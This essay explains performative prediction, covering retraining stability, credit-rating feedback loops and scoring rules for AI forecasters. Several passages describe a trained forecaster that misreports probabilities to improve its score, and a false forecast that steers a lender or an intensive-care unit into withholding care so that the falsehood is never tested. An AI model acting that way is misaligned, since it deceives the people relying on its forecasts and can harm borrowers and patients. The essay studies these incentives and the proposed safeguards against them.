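Replacing retraining with a cleverer method does not generally solve the problem. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists doubt that a fast algorithm exists for that task. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model.

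The difficulty comes from having many parameters. When the forecast is one number and the response function is continuous, a lender can search by trying the middle of the range, moving up if more borrowers default than forecast and down if fewer do, and halving the range each time.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proposes controlling strong feedback with a penalty on large forecasts, a technique called regularisation. He assumes that the outcome has a component the model doesn't influence, such as the quality of a video, and proves that a large enough penalty makes retraining converge to a scaled version of that component. This could work well for ranking videos, but it is less suitable for setting prices. Suppose the true default rate is 0.02 + 1.2p, where p is the forecast. Without a penalty, the forecasts keep rising. With a penalty of 0.5 in Hardt's formula, they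 settle at 6.7% while 10% of borrowers default, because the penalty holds the forecasts below the true rate. Anagnostides and colleagues add that heavier regularisation may remove the meaningful equilibria.

Hardt offers a shortcut for weak feedback that could save a lender several years. If the response function is a straight line, three successive forecasts are enough to calculate where retraining will end. The loan's first three forecasts are 7.20%, 9.26% and 10.29%, so the steps are 2.06 and 1.03 points. The second step is half the first, and on a straight line each later step would halve again. The remaining steps would then add up to another 1.03 points, putting the end point at about 11.3%. The true end point is 11.4%, and the estimate is slightly off because the loan's response function curves.

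Real default rates are noisier. With 10,000 loans a year, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 0.3 percentage points. The ratio between the steps could easily be 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5. With the same first step, those ratios would put the end point at 10.1% or 14.1%.

### A stable model can be the worst one

A lender can check whether its model is stable by refitting it to the latest data and seeing whether the model changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never give a reason to change them. The lender has no such check for whether its model is optimal, because that depends on the data that every other model would have produced.

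Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which the only stable model is the worst of all. The model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the data are a single number z = εθ, and the loss is

−βθz + (γ/2)θ².

This rewards a model for having the same sign as the data and penalises it for being large. With β and γ set to 1 and ε to 0.75, the performative risk is −0.25θ², so the best models are −1 and 1 and the worst is 0. Retraining sets the new θ equal to z, which is three-quarters of the old θ. Starting from 1, one of the best models, θ falls to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 and approaches 0, while the performative risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14, −0.08 and −0.04. Each refit makes the model fit the last round's data better but perform worse once the data change in response.

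The retraining theorem applies here because ε = 0.75 is below γ/β = 1. In this family of examples, retraining leads to the worst model whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The 2020 paper also proved an upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal models, but in these cases the bound is at least as large as the distance between the best and worst models.

The example depends on an unusual loss. Adding z²/2 would turn the loss into half the squared error between θ and z. On fixed data the extra term wouldn't change which model is best, but here it would make 0 the best model instead of the worst. The example therefore doesn't show that a forecaster judged by squared error can end up in this position, though Perdomo's later work does.

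### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

In its stricter versions, Perdomo's randomised method aims for multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be right on average within each of many groups and at different levels of the forecast, as well as overall. A list of tests defines the requirement. Each test c is a function of a person's features x and the forecast p, and the forecasts pass if

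the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is close to zero.

For example, a test that equals 1 for self-employed applicants and 0 for everyone else checks whether the forecasts are too high or too low for the self-employed.

One algorithm that achieves this keeps a record of its past errors. For each possible next forecast, it adds up those errors, giving more weight to those from similar people and similar forecasts. The total is positive if forecasts of that kind have been too low and negative if they have been too high. The algorithm picks the forecast at which the total is zero, or picks 0 or 1 if there is none. Whatever happens next, the errors can't build up systematically in any direction that the tests detect. After many rounds, the forecaster draws one of its past forecasting rules at random for each new person.

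Perdomo proved that this works for any response function, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of outcomes. With 100 tests and 95% confidence, his bound on the error is about 2 percentage points after a million outcomes and 21 points after 10,000. Actual errors would probably be smaller. But the average error within a group that makes up a tenth of the applicants could be ten times the bound. The algorithm also needs each outcome before it makes the next forecast, which is a serious obstacle if a loan lasts a year.

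For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo also proved that suitably multicalibrated forecasts are stable under squared error. He then constructed a case in which they are useless. It has no features, only an event whose true probability depends on the forecast:

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

No single forecast is correct, because the true probability is always one point away from the forecast. But if the forecaster says 50% half the time and slightly more than 50% the other half, the true probability is 51% in the first case and 49% in the second, so the errors cancel. A test could detect these errors only by treating forecasts as close as 50% and 50.001% very differently, and no test that varies continuously with the forecast does that. The forecaster can therefore pass all such tests with as small an error as it likes.

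The forecaster's average Brier score is about 0.25, nearly the worst any forecast can get here. It says roughly 50% every time, so its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. If it had announced 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time and the score would have been 0.01. Announcing 100% would have made the event happen 99% of the time and produced the same score, even though those results are very different for a borrower if the event is a default.

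### Stability from low regret

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, February 2026) extends the randomised approach beyond calibration to online learners, which update their model after each new piece of data. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard methods have this property, including versions of gradient descent.

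They proved that if a learner has sublinear regret, a random draw from all the models it has used is stable, up to an error of

regret after T rounds ÷ T.

The proof is short because it builds on existing guarantees of low regret, which hold even against an opponent who sees the current model and then picks the data to make it fail. A population that reacts to forecasts can do no more harm than such an opponent. The rest of the proof shows that random variation in which cases arrive averages out.

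Suppose the hospital with the 20% cut-off refits to all its past months, not just the last one. If its old records count as one month at 25%, its monthly forecasts are 25%, 17.5%, 20%, 17.5%, 19%, 20%, 18.6%, 19.4% and 20%. The forecasts stay close to 20%, and in the long run the hospital sends nurses in one month out of three. No fixed forecast would have scored noticeably better on those months, even though each month's forecast is far from that month's outcome.

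This result does not require the limit on sensitivity, outcomes that change continuously with forecasts, or a smooth and strongly convex loss. It still requires bounded losses and a learner with low regret, which is usually available when the loss is convex. The error falls roughly in proportion to 1/T if the loss is strongly convex, and in proportion to 1/√T if it is only convex.

In exchange, the lender has to accept a mixture of models. Two identical applicants may get different forecasts, and therefore different interest rates, depending on which model the lender draws. Regulators and borrowers might reasonably object, even if the forecasts are stable on average.

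The method also requires the lender to deploy many models. In September, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced the number in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*. For a model with ten parameters and an error tolerance of 0.01, their formula gives about 46 deployments, ignoring constants and minor factors, where the earlier method would need around 10,000 for a convex loss. They note that a large platform may deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. A lender that waits a year for each set of outcomes would still need decades.

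The September paper also connects the old and new kinds of stability by showing that, when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model. But Farina and Perdomo call the older restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice", partly because doctors and schools often act on cut-offs.

### Applying the theorems to a loan market

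The basic framework assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the lender uses it. But a loan market also changes for reasons other than the model. If the lender's cost of funds fell from 5% to 3% during the retraining in the table, the self-consistent forecast would drop from 11.4% to 9.6%, and the lender would be retraining toward the wrong number. Hardt shows that when conditions keep changing, there may be no single stable point. Retraining can still remove the effect of a bad starting forecast, but the three-forecast shortcut no longer works.

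Borrowers also carry debts from earlier years, so today's defaults depend on past rates as well as the current one. Farina and Perdomo allow for any such dependence on history, but with a weaker guarantee, namely that no fixed model would have done better on the data that actually arose. The guarantee doesn't cover the rates and data that different forecasts would have produced.

When a market has several lenders making forecasts, the guarantee available before the 2026 result required their combined influence to be small, which becomes harder as more lenders join. If every lender had the invented loan's figure of 0.54, the condition would hold for three lenders and fail for four. The 2026 result covers any number of lenders as long as they all use low-regret methods, but an outsider can't easily verify that they do.

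A lender might test a model in one region before using it everywhere. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how far such a trial can mislead. In the worst case, the people in the trial behave as the model predicts and the wider population does the opposite. The paper uses German records of job seekers to examine an employment service that offers training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The more people the service assigns to training, the weaker the guarantee about how well the model will work across the population.

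Retraining also cannot correct a first forecast above the lender's 30% limit, because the lender makes no loans at that level and so sees no outcomes.

The sensitivity of a real market has to be measured, because none of the theorems gives it. A lender whose forecasts have settled cannot easily measure it, because it charges similar borrowers the same rate every year and never sees how they would respond to a different rate.

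## Theory: choosing among several forecasts that would each come true

In the invented loan example, only one forecast would come true, because the lender refuses anyone whose stated risk is above 30%. If the lender lent to everyone at the break-even rate, a second forecast would also come true.

| Stated risk | Rate | Defaults among 10,000 borrowers | Lender's result per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|
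| 11.4% | 18.5% | 1,140 | 0 |
| 52.6% | 121.5% | 5,260 | 0 |

Both forecasts are about the same applicant and use the same evidence. Both are honest in Oesterheld and colleagues' sense, and the lender breaks even either way, but the second leads to about 4,120 more defaults.

Retraining shrinks a small error near the 11.4% forecast, where the sensitivity is 0.54. Near the 52.6% forecast, the sensitivity is about 1.9, so an error of one point grows to nearly two by the next year. A lender that starts at 50% would state 48%, 45% and 40% in the following years and eventually reach 11.4%. A lender that starts at 55% would state 57%, 62% and 76%, and then every borrower would default. Certain default is therefore a third self-consistent forecast, at least for a lender that never stops lending. The 52.6% forecast is performatively stable, but in practice it only separates the starting points that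 lead to 11.4% from those that lead to certain default.

Several self-consistent forecasts can exist only where feedback is strong. Between 11.4% and 52.6%, the stated risk and the true risk both rise by 41 points, so the average sensitivity of the true risk to the stated risk is 1 over that range. If the sensitivity stays below 1 everywhere, there can't be a second self-consistent forecast. There also can't be a second one if raising the stated risk lowers the true risk, because a falling response function meets the diagonal, where the two risks are equal, at most once.

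The bank run that Oesterheld and colleagues imagine has the same structure. Their response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

where p is the newspaper's forecast of a run. The last term is zero at each self-consistent forecast. The sensitivity is 0.4 at 10%, about 1.2 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. A newspaper that keeps revising its forecast to match its readers' reactions will end at 10% if it starts at 59%, and at 90% if it starts at 61%, although the bank's finances are the same in both cases.

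### Manso's model of credit ratings

Credit rating agencies face this problem in a market where their forecasts affect prices. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models a firm that pays more interest when its rating falls. Many contracts contain clauses with this effect, called rating triggers. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of firms reported having some. A firm that keeps replacing short-term debt is in a similar position even without such a clause, because new lenders look at its rating.

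The firm's cash flow rises and falls at random. Its owners keep paying interest while they think a recovery is worth waiting for, and default once cash flow drops to a level they have chosen. The agency sets the cash flow a firm needs for each rating, so that each rating matches a fixed range of default probabilities. Manso assumes the agency wants only to be accurate.

If the agency demands a higher cash flow for a good rating, the firm spends more time paying the higher coupon (the interest on its debt), so keeping it running is worth less to its owners. They default sooner, at a higher cash flow. This makes default more likely at any given cash flow, so the agency has to raise its requirement further to keep its ratings accurate.

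An equilibrium is a set of ratings and a default decision that are each right given the other. Because harsher ratings cause earlier default and earlier default justifies harsher ratings, a theorem by Alfred Tarski guarantees that there is a most lenient equilibrium and a harshest one. Manso finds the most lenient equilibrium by starting from the most generous ratings possible, working out when the owners would default, setting accurate ratings for that decision, and repeating until nothing changes. Starting from the harshest ratings possible leads to the harshest equilibrium. If both searches reach the same equilibrium, it is the firm's only one.

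In a numerical example, the firm's cash flow tends to return to an average of 1. The firm pays 0.75 in after-tax interest with the better of two ratings and 1.3 with the worse, and bankruptcy destroys 20% of its value. The present value of expected bankruptcy losses is about 10% of the firm's asset value in the harsh equilibrium and close to zero in the lenient one, although the ratings are equally accurate in both. Bankruptcy costs are the only waste in the model, so the lenient equilibrium is better overall.

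The example depends on the assumption that cash flow tends to return to an average. When Manso instead models cash flow as geometric Brownian motion, a standard random process with no average to return to, only one equilibrium remains. He prefers the first assumption because competition should pull profits back towards a normal level, and several studies of company earnings support it.

### The credit cliff

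A small shock can remove the lenient equilibrium and leave only the harsh one. To stay accurate, an agency would then have to cut the rating by several grades at once, or the firm might default immediately. The industry calls this a credit cliff.

The invented loan has one too. If the lender pays c for its funds, the response function is 0.4(1 + c)/(1 − p) − 0.36. As c rises from 5% to 10% and then 15%, the lower self-consistent forecast rises from 11.4% to 17.0% and then 27.1%, while the upper one falls. The two meet at 32% when c is 15.6%, and above that cost there is no self-consistent forecast. At 16%, no interest rate would cover the defaults it causes, so a rise in the cost of funds from 15% to 16% would end lending to people who could have borrowed the day before. A lender that tracked its sensitivity would get some warning, because the sensitivity at the lower forecast rises from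 0.54 to 0.87 as c goes from 5% to 15%.

### Selecting the better outcome with a small fee

Rating agencies have found this circularity awkward. A few days after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard & Poor's said that it did not usually count rating triggers against a firm: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". But a firm with triggers will default sooner than an otherwise identical firm without them, so a rating that ignores them is inaccurate.

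Moody's decided in 2002 to test whether firms could survive if their rating triggers went off. Manso argues that failing such a test is not enough to justify a downgrade. The test assumes harsh ratings, and the firm might survive under lenient ratings that would be just as accurate. An agency that downgraded every firm that failed the test would be choosing the worse equilibrium.

Since accuracy alone can't settle which rating the agency chooses, Manso gives it a second motive, a small fee that the rated firm pays for as long as it survives. If the fee is tiny compared with the value of the agency's reputation, the agency won't sacrifice accuracy to earn it. But among equally accurate ratings, it will choose the ones that let the firm survive longest.

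Rated firms already pay the agencies, and critics have long complained that this biases ratings in the firms' favour. Manso's argument works only if the fee is small, and he cites mixed evidence on whether fees sway the agencies. A study of corporate bonds found that agencies cared mainly about their reputations, while a study of mortgage-backed securities found that they gave large issuers higher ratings than they deserved. The mortgage market had a few very large customers, and losing one would have been expensive.

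Lenient ratings can also do harm by changing how firms invest. Goldstein and Huang (2020), in *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments*, model an agency that gives the same high rating to every firm above some minimum quality, including some that will take on bad risks. Investors know this, but they can still infer from the rating that a firm is not among the very worst, so they lend to it more cheaply. Cheaper credit encourages stronger firms to choose safer and more profitable projects, but some weaker firms that should have closed use it to gamble on projects that will probably fail but would rescue them if they succeeded. The net effect can be good or bad, and is more likely to be bad when the gamble has a large possible payoff. Manso accepts that harsh ratings might be better if owners could change the firm's investments, which his model doesn't allow.

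### Competing agencies

In Manso's model, whether competition between agencies protects borrowers from a harsh one depends on how contracts treat a firm with two different ratings. If the coupon follows the worse rating, only the harsh equilibrium survives. When both agencies are lenient and one switches to the harsh standard, the coupon rises and the firm defaults sooner, so the harsh rating turns out to be accurate and the lenient one inaccurate. If the coupon follows the better rating, the same reasoning leaves only the lenient equilibrium. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts in which 22 used the better rating, 20 the worse and 8 an average, so contracts don't consistently protect borrowers.

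In practice, competition has often made ratings more generous. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied Fitch's growth in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. As Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose but became worse at predicting default. A move from one of Manso's equilibria to another would have left accuracy unchanged, so this looks more like the bias that critics fear. For government debt between 2000 and 2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that the two agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Whether ratings rise or fall seems to depend on which competitor is growing as well as on the amount of competition.

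### What accuracy checks miss

A rating agency can push outcomes one way even without a fee or a bias. *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2016) models a government whose creditors decide whether to renew their short-term loans. The government defaults if more creditors demand repayment than its reserves can cover. An agency with some private information about the reserves gives a good or bad rating and cares only about being right.

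When creditors badly need cash, only those with encouraging private information are willing to renew their loans. A good rating adds little to what they already believe, while a bad one can change their minds. The bad rating therefore does more to bring about the outcome it predicts, which makes it attractive to an agency that wants a good record. When creditors have less need for cash, the good rating has more influence, so ratings raise the risk of default when it is already high and lower it when it is low.

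Holden and colleagues also consider an agency that knows the reserves exactly. It could require reserves of either 20% or 80% of the debt now due for a good rating, and every rating would come true in either case. A country with reserves of 50% would survive under the first standard and default under the second. Nobody could tell from the agency's perfect record that its choice of standard had determined whether the country defaulted.

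The same is true of the loan, where a lender's records would look as well calibrated at 52.6% as at 11.4%. Perdomo describes a stricter test, in which an examiner tries to tell the real outcomes from ones simulated using the stated probabilities. Both of the loan's self-consistent forecasts would also pass that test. An auditor could notice the extra 4,120 defaults only by knowing what would have happened at a rate the lender never charged.

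Scoring the forecasts doesn't help either, because Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no events a proper scoring rule favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an average Brier penalty of 0.09, so an AI trained on that score would have no reason to prefer the bank's survival. The loan example is worse, because the score favours the forecast of certain default, which has a penalty of zero, over the forecast of 11.4%, which has a penalty of 0.101.

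Somebody therefore has to decide, preferably in advance, how the forecaster chooses. Fybish and Susnjak think that high-impact uses such as credit scoring need governance however strong or weak the feedback is. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose an AI in which one part makes predictions and another decides which to release. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, explains that the second part would break ties using written criteria that outsiders can audit. One possible criterion is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm, which would select 11.4% for the loan.

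### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes that the AI report a set of probabilities worked out by a rule that people fix beforehand, which would leave the AI nothing to choose. He worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom to pick among true answers, perhaps to make the world easier to predict.

The rule requires an estimate of what would happen after every possible answer. Write f(C) for the probability of the event if the AI answers with the set C, and f(∅) for the probability if it gives no answer, which serves as a baseline. Heitzig calls a set strongly self-consistent if

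C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where C′ ⊆ C means that C′ is any part of C, including the empty set and C itself. Someone who receives the answer may narrow it down to one part and act on that. The equation requires the resulting probability to be in the set, whichever part they choose. It also keeps out any probability that no such choice would produce.

Heitzig builds the smallest set of this kind by starting from the empty set. Its only subset is itself, so the first step produces only the baseline. The second step adds the probability that would result if people acted on the baseline. Each later step works out what would happen after every combination of the values found so far, and adds the results. A growing set keeps all its earlier subsets, so no step removes a value that an earlier one added. If the values approach a limit without reaching it, Heitzig includes the limit too.

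The final set is the least fixed point, which lies inside every other strongly self-consistent set. Tarski's theorem, which is also the basis for Manso's two equilibria, guarantees that this set exists. Only one set can lie inside all the others, so the AI has no choice left to make once it has estimated people's reactions. The rule doesn't favour high or low probabilities, because it compares sets only by whether one contains another.

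Heitzig gives an example in which the answer is still untidy. A startup founder's company has a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success if the AI announces that figure, and a 40% chance if the AI says nothing. Announcing a wide range of probabilities unsettles the founder, which moves the chance of success back towards 40%. The smallest set covers everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, although either forecast would have come true if announced.

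The answer is simpler if it must be an interval. Heitzig assumes that the response function is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those that announcing its individual values would produce. Under these assumptions, the interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated forecasting from the baseline would reach.

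For the loan, the baseline can be the 7.2% default rate at today's price, since the lender will keep charging 8% if it gets no forecast. The interval then widens in the same steps as retraining until it covers 7.2% to 11.4%.

### Whether a lender could price from an interval

A lender still has to charge a single rate. If it based that rate on the midpoint of the interval, 9.3%, it would lose 1.2 per 100 lent, as in the second year of retraining. It would break even only by using the top of the interval, which is the self-consistent forecast.

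Always using the top of the interval wouldn't work either. If the lender charged 40% today, the baseline would be 20% and the interval would run from 11.4% to 20%. Using the top, the lender would then charge 31.3%, although 18.5% would be enough to break even. The AI in this example knows exactly how borrowers react, so the interval's width comes entirely from the gap between today's price and the price that repeated forecasting would lead to. Readers could easily mistake that width for a margin of error.

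The baseline also determines which self-consistent forecasts the interval includes. If a lender has no refusal rule and charges 125% today, the baseline is 54% and the interval runs from 54% to 100%. Heitzig defends leaving out the lower forecasts on the grounds that someone who starts at that baseline and follows the forecasts would never reach them. But then what a borrower pays in future depends on a past price, and a lender that wanted a particular answer could change its price before asking. Heitzig also offers a variant that includes every self-consistent forecast. With a baseline of 7.2%, its interval would run from 7.2% to 100%, which is too wide to set a price.

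Intervals are more useful for decisions with a threshold. A lender with a 30% limit could accept applicants whose whole interval is below it, refuse those whose whole interval is above it, and refer the rest to staff. Heitzig suggests a similar check for potentially harmful AI outputs, using the upper end of the range to decide whether to release, withhold or refer them.

For setting a price, a schedule of probabilities, one for each price, seems better than an interval. It would show the lender that both 18.5% and 121.5% break even, and the lender would have to choose between them openly. The newspaper predicting a bank run can't use a schedule, because its forecast affects readers directly and there is no price for the probabilities to depend on. It could always publish the lowest self-consistent forecast, which would be 10%. This rule would give the AI no more discretion than Heitzig's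 rule does. Either rule requires knowing how readers would react to forecasts that the newspaper never publishes, and Heitzig leaves open how an AI could learn that.

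## Theory: which training rewards produce honest forecasts

A rule for choosing among self-consistent forecasts is useful only if training produces a forecaster that states such forecasts. Developers who train language models to forecast often reward them with a proper scoring rule. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents by reinforcement learning, explains the appeal. A forecaster can miss the true probability because it lacks evidence or misreports what its evidence supports. Developers can calculate a strictly proper score without knowing the true probability. The score also discourages misreporting, but it loses this advantage when the forecast changes the outcome.

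### Why the Brier score rewards a forecast of 0%

With f(p) as the true probability, the average Brier penalty becomes

[p − f(p)]² + f(p)[1 − f(p)].

The squared gap is the forecaster's error, and the rest measures how unpredictable the borrower is. For the invented loan, the figures are:

| Stated risk | True risk | Squared gap | Unpredictability | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0564 | 0.060 |
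| 7.2% | 9.3% | 0.0004 | 0.0840 | 0.084 |
| 11.4% | 11.4% | 0 | 0.1011 | 0.101 |
| 20% | 16.5% | 0.0012 | 0.1378 | 0.139 |

The honest report of 11.4% leaves no gap between the stated and true probabilities, but it leads to an 18.5% interest rate, at which borrowers are harder to predict. Reporting 0% creates a six-point gap, which adds only 0.0036 to the penalty once squared, while the drop in unpredictability lowers the penalty by 0.0447. The penalty rises as the report increases from 0% to the lender's 30% limit, so 0% has the lowest penalty of any report in the lending range.

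The slope of the penalty shows where the incentive comes from. If the stated risk rises slightly, the penalty changes at the rate

2[p − f(p)] + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The part in square brackets rewards accuracy. The rest is a steering term, which rewards the forecaster for moving the borrower towards a more predictable outcome. At a forecast of 11.4%, the accuracy term is zero but the steering term is 0.54 × 0.77, or about 0.41, so the forecaster gains by lowering the forecast. The steering term is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 50%.

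Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth, strictly proper scores. For a smooth response function drawn at random from a sufficiently varied range, the best report is almost never self-consistent. The theorem does not cover reports that give some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%.

Switching to another proper score changes the distortion but doesn't remove it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several strictly proper rewards and notes that they all have the same best report, but for the loan their best reports differ. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a stated 0% would bring an infinite penalty whenever a borrower defaulted. The best report under this score is about 2.9%, at which 7.2% of borrowers default.

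In the loan example, the distortion happens to help the borrower. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example where it kills people. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. The forecaster scores best by reporting exactly 70%, which withholds the care. The average Brier penalty for that report is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast high enough to trigger the care.

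### How large the error can be

For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best report p satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|,

where L is the greatest sensitivity anywhere in the range. The error is therefore at most half of L, so a sensitivity of 0.1 allows an error of up to five percentage points. Some response functions reach the limit. If the sensitivity is 0.2 everywhere and the self-consistent forecast is 12.5%, the best report is 0%, and the event then happens 10% of the time. When L is below 1, the best report is also at most L/(1 − L) × |p − 0.5| away from the self-consistent forecast.

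They also generated 1,000 random straight-line response functions for events with five possible outcomes, and found the best report in the 948 cases where the search finished within two minutes. The average distance between the stated and true probabilities was 0.100, about the error a forecaster would make by overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. Large errors are therefore common among random functions of this kind, but these figures don't measure how often they occur in lending.

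For yes-or-no events, a proper score can be designed to make the error as small as desired. Proper scores can penalize the same small mistake more heavily at some probabilities than at others. If the penalty grows exponentially with the stated probability, at a rate k, the best report is wrong by f′(p)/k. The loan's sensitivity, f′(p), reaches 0.86, so guaranteeing an error below one percentage point requires k = 86. The best report is then 12.8%, and 12.2% of borrowers default.

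However, this score penalizes mistakes very unevenly. With k = 86, the penalty for a small mistake at 20% is about 5,400 times the penalty for the same mistake at 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a model trained this way may predict badly wherever the penalties are small. They also prove that every proper score with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

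The fix doesn't work with three or more outcomes. A lender that wants separate probabilities for "repays on time", "repays late" and "defaults" can't choose a proper score that guarantees an arbitrarily small error for every response function of a given sensitivity. When the forecast's influence is weak, the smallest error that any score can guarantee is still roughly proportional to that influence.

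### Holding the outcome fixed

Training can instead leave out the steering term. The model states a forecast p, the lender acts on it, and a share q of the borrowers default. Training then adjusts p to reduce (p − q)², treating q as constant. For example, when the model forecasts 7.2%, 9.3% of borrowers default. The slope with q held constant is −0.04, so training raises the forecast. Including the steering term would change the slope to +0.38, and training would lower the forecast instead.

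If retraining converges, repeating the update leads to a self-consistent forecast. If there are several such forecasts, the model gets no extra reward for choosing one over another.

Ordinary supervised learning already works this way, because it takes the outcomes in its data as given. Reinforcement learning on live loans instead tries different forecasts, scores each one after the lender has acted, and makes the high-scoring ones more common. The steering term therefore enters the training even if no programmer specified it. Training on events that have already happened avoids this. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* describes one such method, which gives the model only evidence from before a cut-off date and scores it on what happened later.

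Training on settled events doesn't fully protect against steering, however. Hudson warns that a model may learn to search for whichever forecast has the best expected score, and then keep doing so in a setting where its forecasts affect outcomes. A developer that runs several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best live score will also tend to keep one that steers.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

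Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose breaking the link between forecast and outcome at random. For each question, a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer. If people see it, the model gets no reward. If they don't, an automatic system waits for the outcome and pays a proper score:

reward = I × S,

where S is the score and I is 1 for an unread answer and 0 otherwise. An unread answer can't change the outcome, so the usual argument for proper scores works again. The model's best policy is to state the probability of the event in a world where nobody reads its answer.

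The experiment used 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company's profit was a fixed number between 0 and 25. If investors saw it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts went unseen. Its error on published forecasts never approached zero, because publishing a forecast of 6 for a company with a baseline profit of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast for that company was 10.5, since publishing it would have produced a profit of 10.5.

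In the loan example, the probability this method elicits depends on what the lender does when it gets no answer. If the lender keeps charging 8%, the model learns to state 7.2%, which is the probability at the current rate and the wrong number for setting a new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn that a model will give a useful answer about whether a medical treatment works only if doctors try the treatment in the cases where the model's answer goes unread.

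The method also wastes data. If the lender hides one answer in 100, then 10,000 applications produce only about 100 scored loans and seven defaults. The method also fails if the lender responds to a hidden answer by asking another model. The original model's best answer then takes account of the other model's answer, so it predicts what happens when people do read a forecast. The same problem could arise if several banks trained separate models on the same applicants.

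The approach doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, explains that a system trained only to continue sequences can make the same kind of forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the unread cases occur only inside the system's planning model. The lender then wouldn't have to hide real answers, but the planning model would have to describe correctly what happens when no one reads the answer.

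### Rewarding a schedule of probabilities

A schedule of probabilities, one for each interest rate, relies on the forecast affecting the borrower only through the rate. Boeken and colleagues call this condition separation and prove that a forecaster who knows only the causal diagram needs it. If the forecast can affect the outcome in any other way, there are possible patterns of reactions for which no schedule is correct.

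Even when a correct schedule exists, the Brier score may reward a false one. Suppose a lender will charge either 20% or 30%, whichever looks more profitable. At 20%, 12% of borrowers default and the lender earns 0.6 per 100 lent. At 30%, 16% default and it earns 4.2. Given an honest schedule, the lender charges 30%, and the model's average penalty is 0.134. If the model instead forecasts that 20% of borrowers would default at the 30% rate, that rate looks unprofitable. The lender then charges 20%, so the false forecast is never tested. Exactly 12% default, as forecast for that rate, and the average penalty falls to 0.106.

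A model could use the same trick in the intensive-care unit. It could correctly report a 90% chance of death without extra care and falsely report an even higher chance with it. The doctors would then withhold the care, and the model's record would look perfect because the false forecast would never be tested.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary proper score prevents this across all the ways a decision maker might respond. For a decision maker who always takes the option that looks best, they propose paying the forecaster an amount equal to the decision maker's result, plus an accuracy bonus too small to be worth causing a worse decision. In the two-rate example, steering the lender to the lower rate costs 3.6 per 100, so any bonus below that amount would be small enough. If the lender can choose any rate, the bonus would have to shrink to almost nothing, because rates as close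 as 18.5% and 18.6% are almost equally profitable. The payment also gives the model a stake in the lender's profit, which a borrower might reasonably dislike, and it doesn't check the model's figures for rates the lender never charges.

### What randomised prices add

Two forecasters who disagree only about a 30% rate will earn the same from any given report if the lender never charges 30%. No score can therefore give each of them a reason to report what they believe. From this argument, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, derive a strict requirement for markets in such forecasts: every available action must have some chance of being chosen. The score must also correct for how rarely each action occurs:

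score = S(forecast for the price charged, outcome) ÷ probability of charging that price.

If the lender charges 30% to 98 applicants in 100 and 20% to the other two, each outcome at the lower rate counts fifty times. The probability of each price cancels out, and the expected penalty is the sum of the penalties at the two rates. That is 0.2400 for the honest schedule and 0.2416 for the one that overstates the risk at 30%. Steering the lender no longer helps, because both rates count equally however often the lender uses them. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if each might be marked and those less likely to be marked carry more weight.

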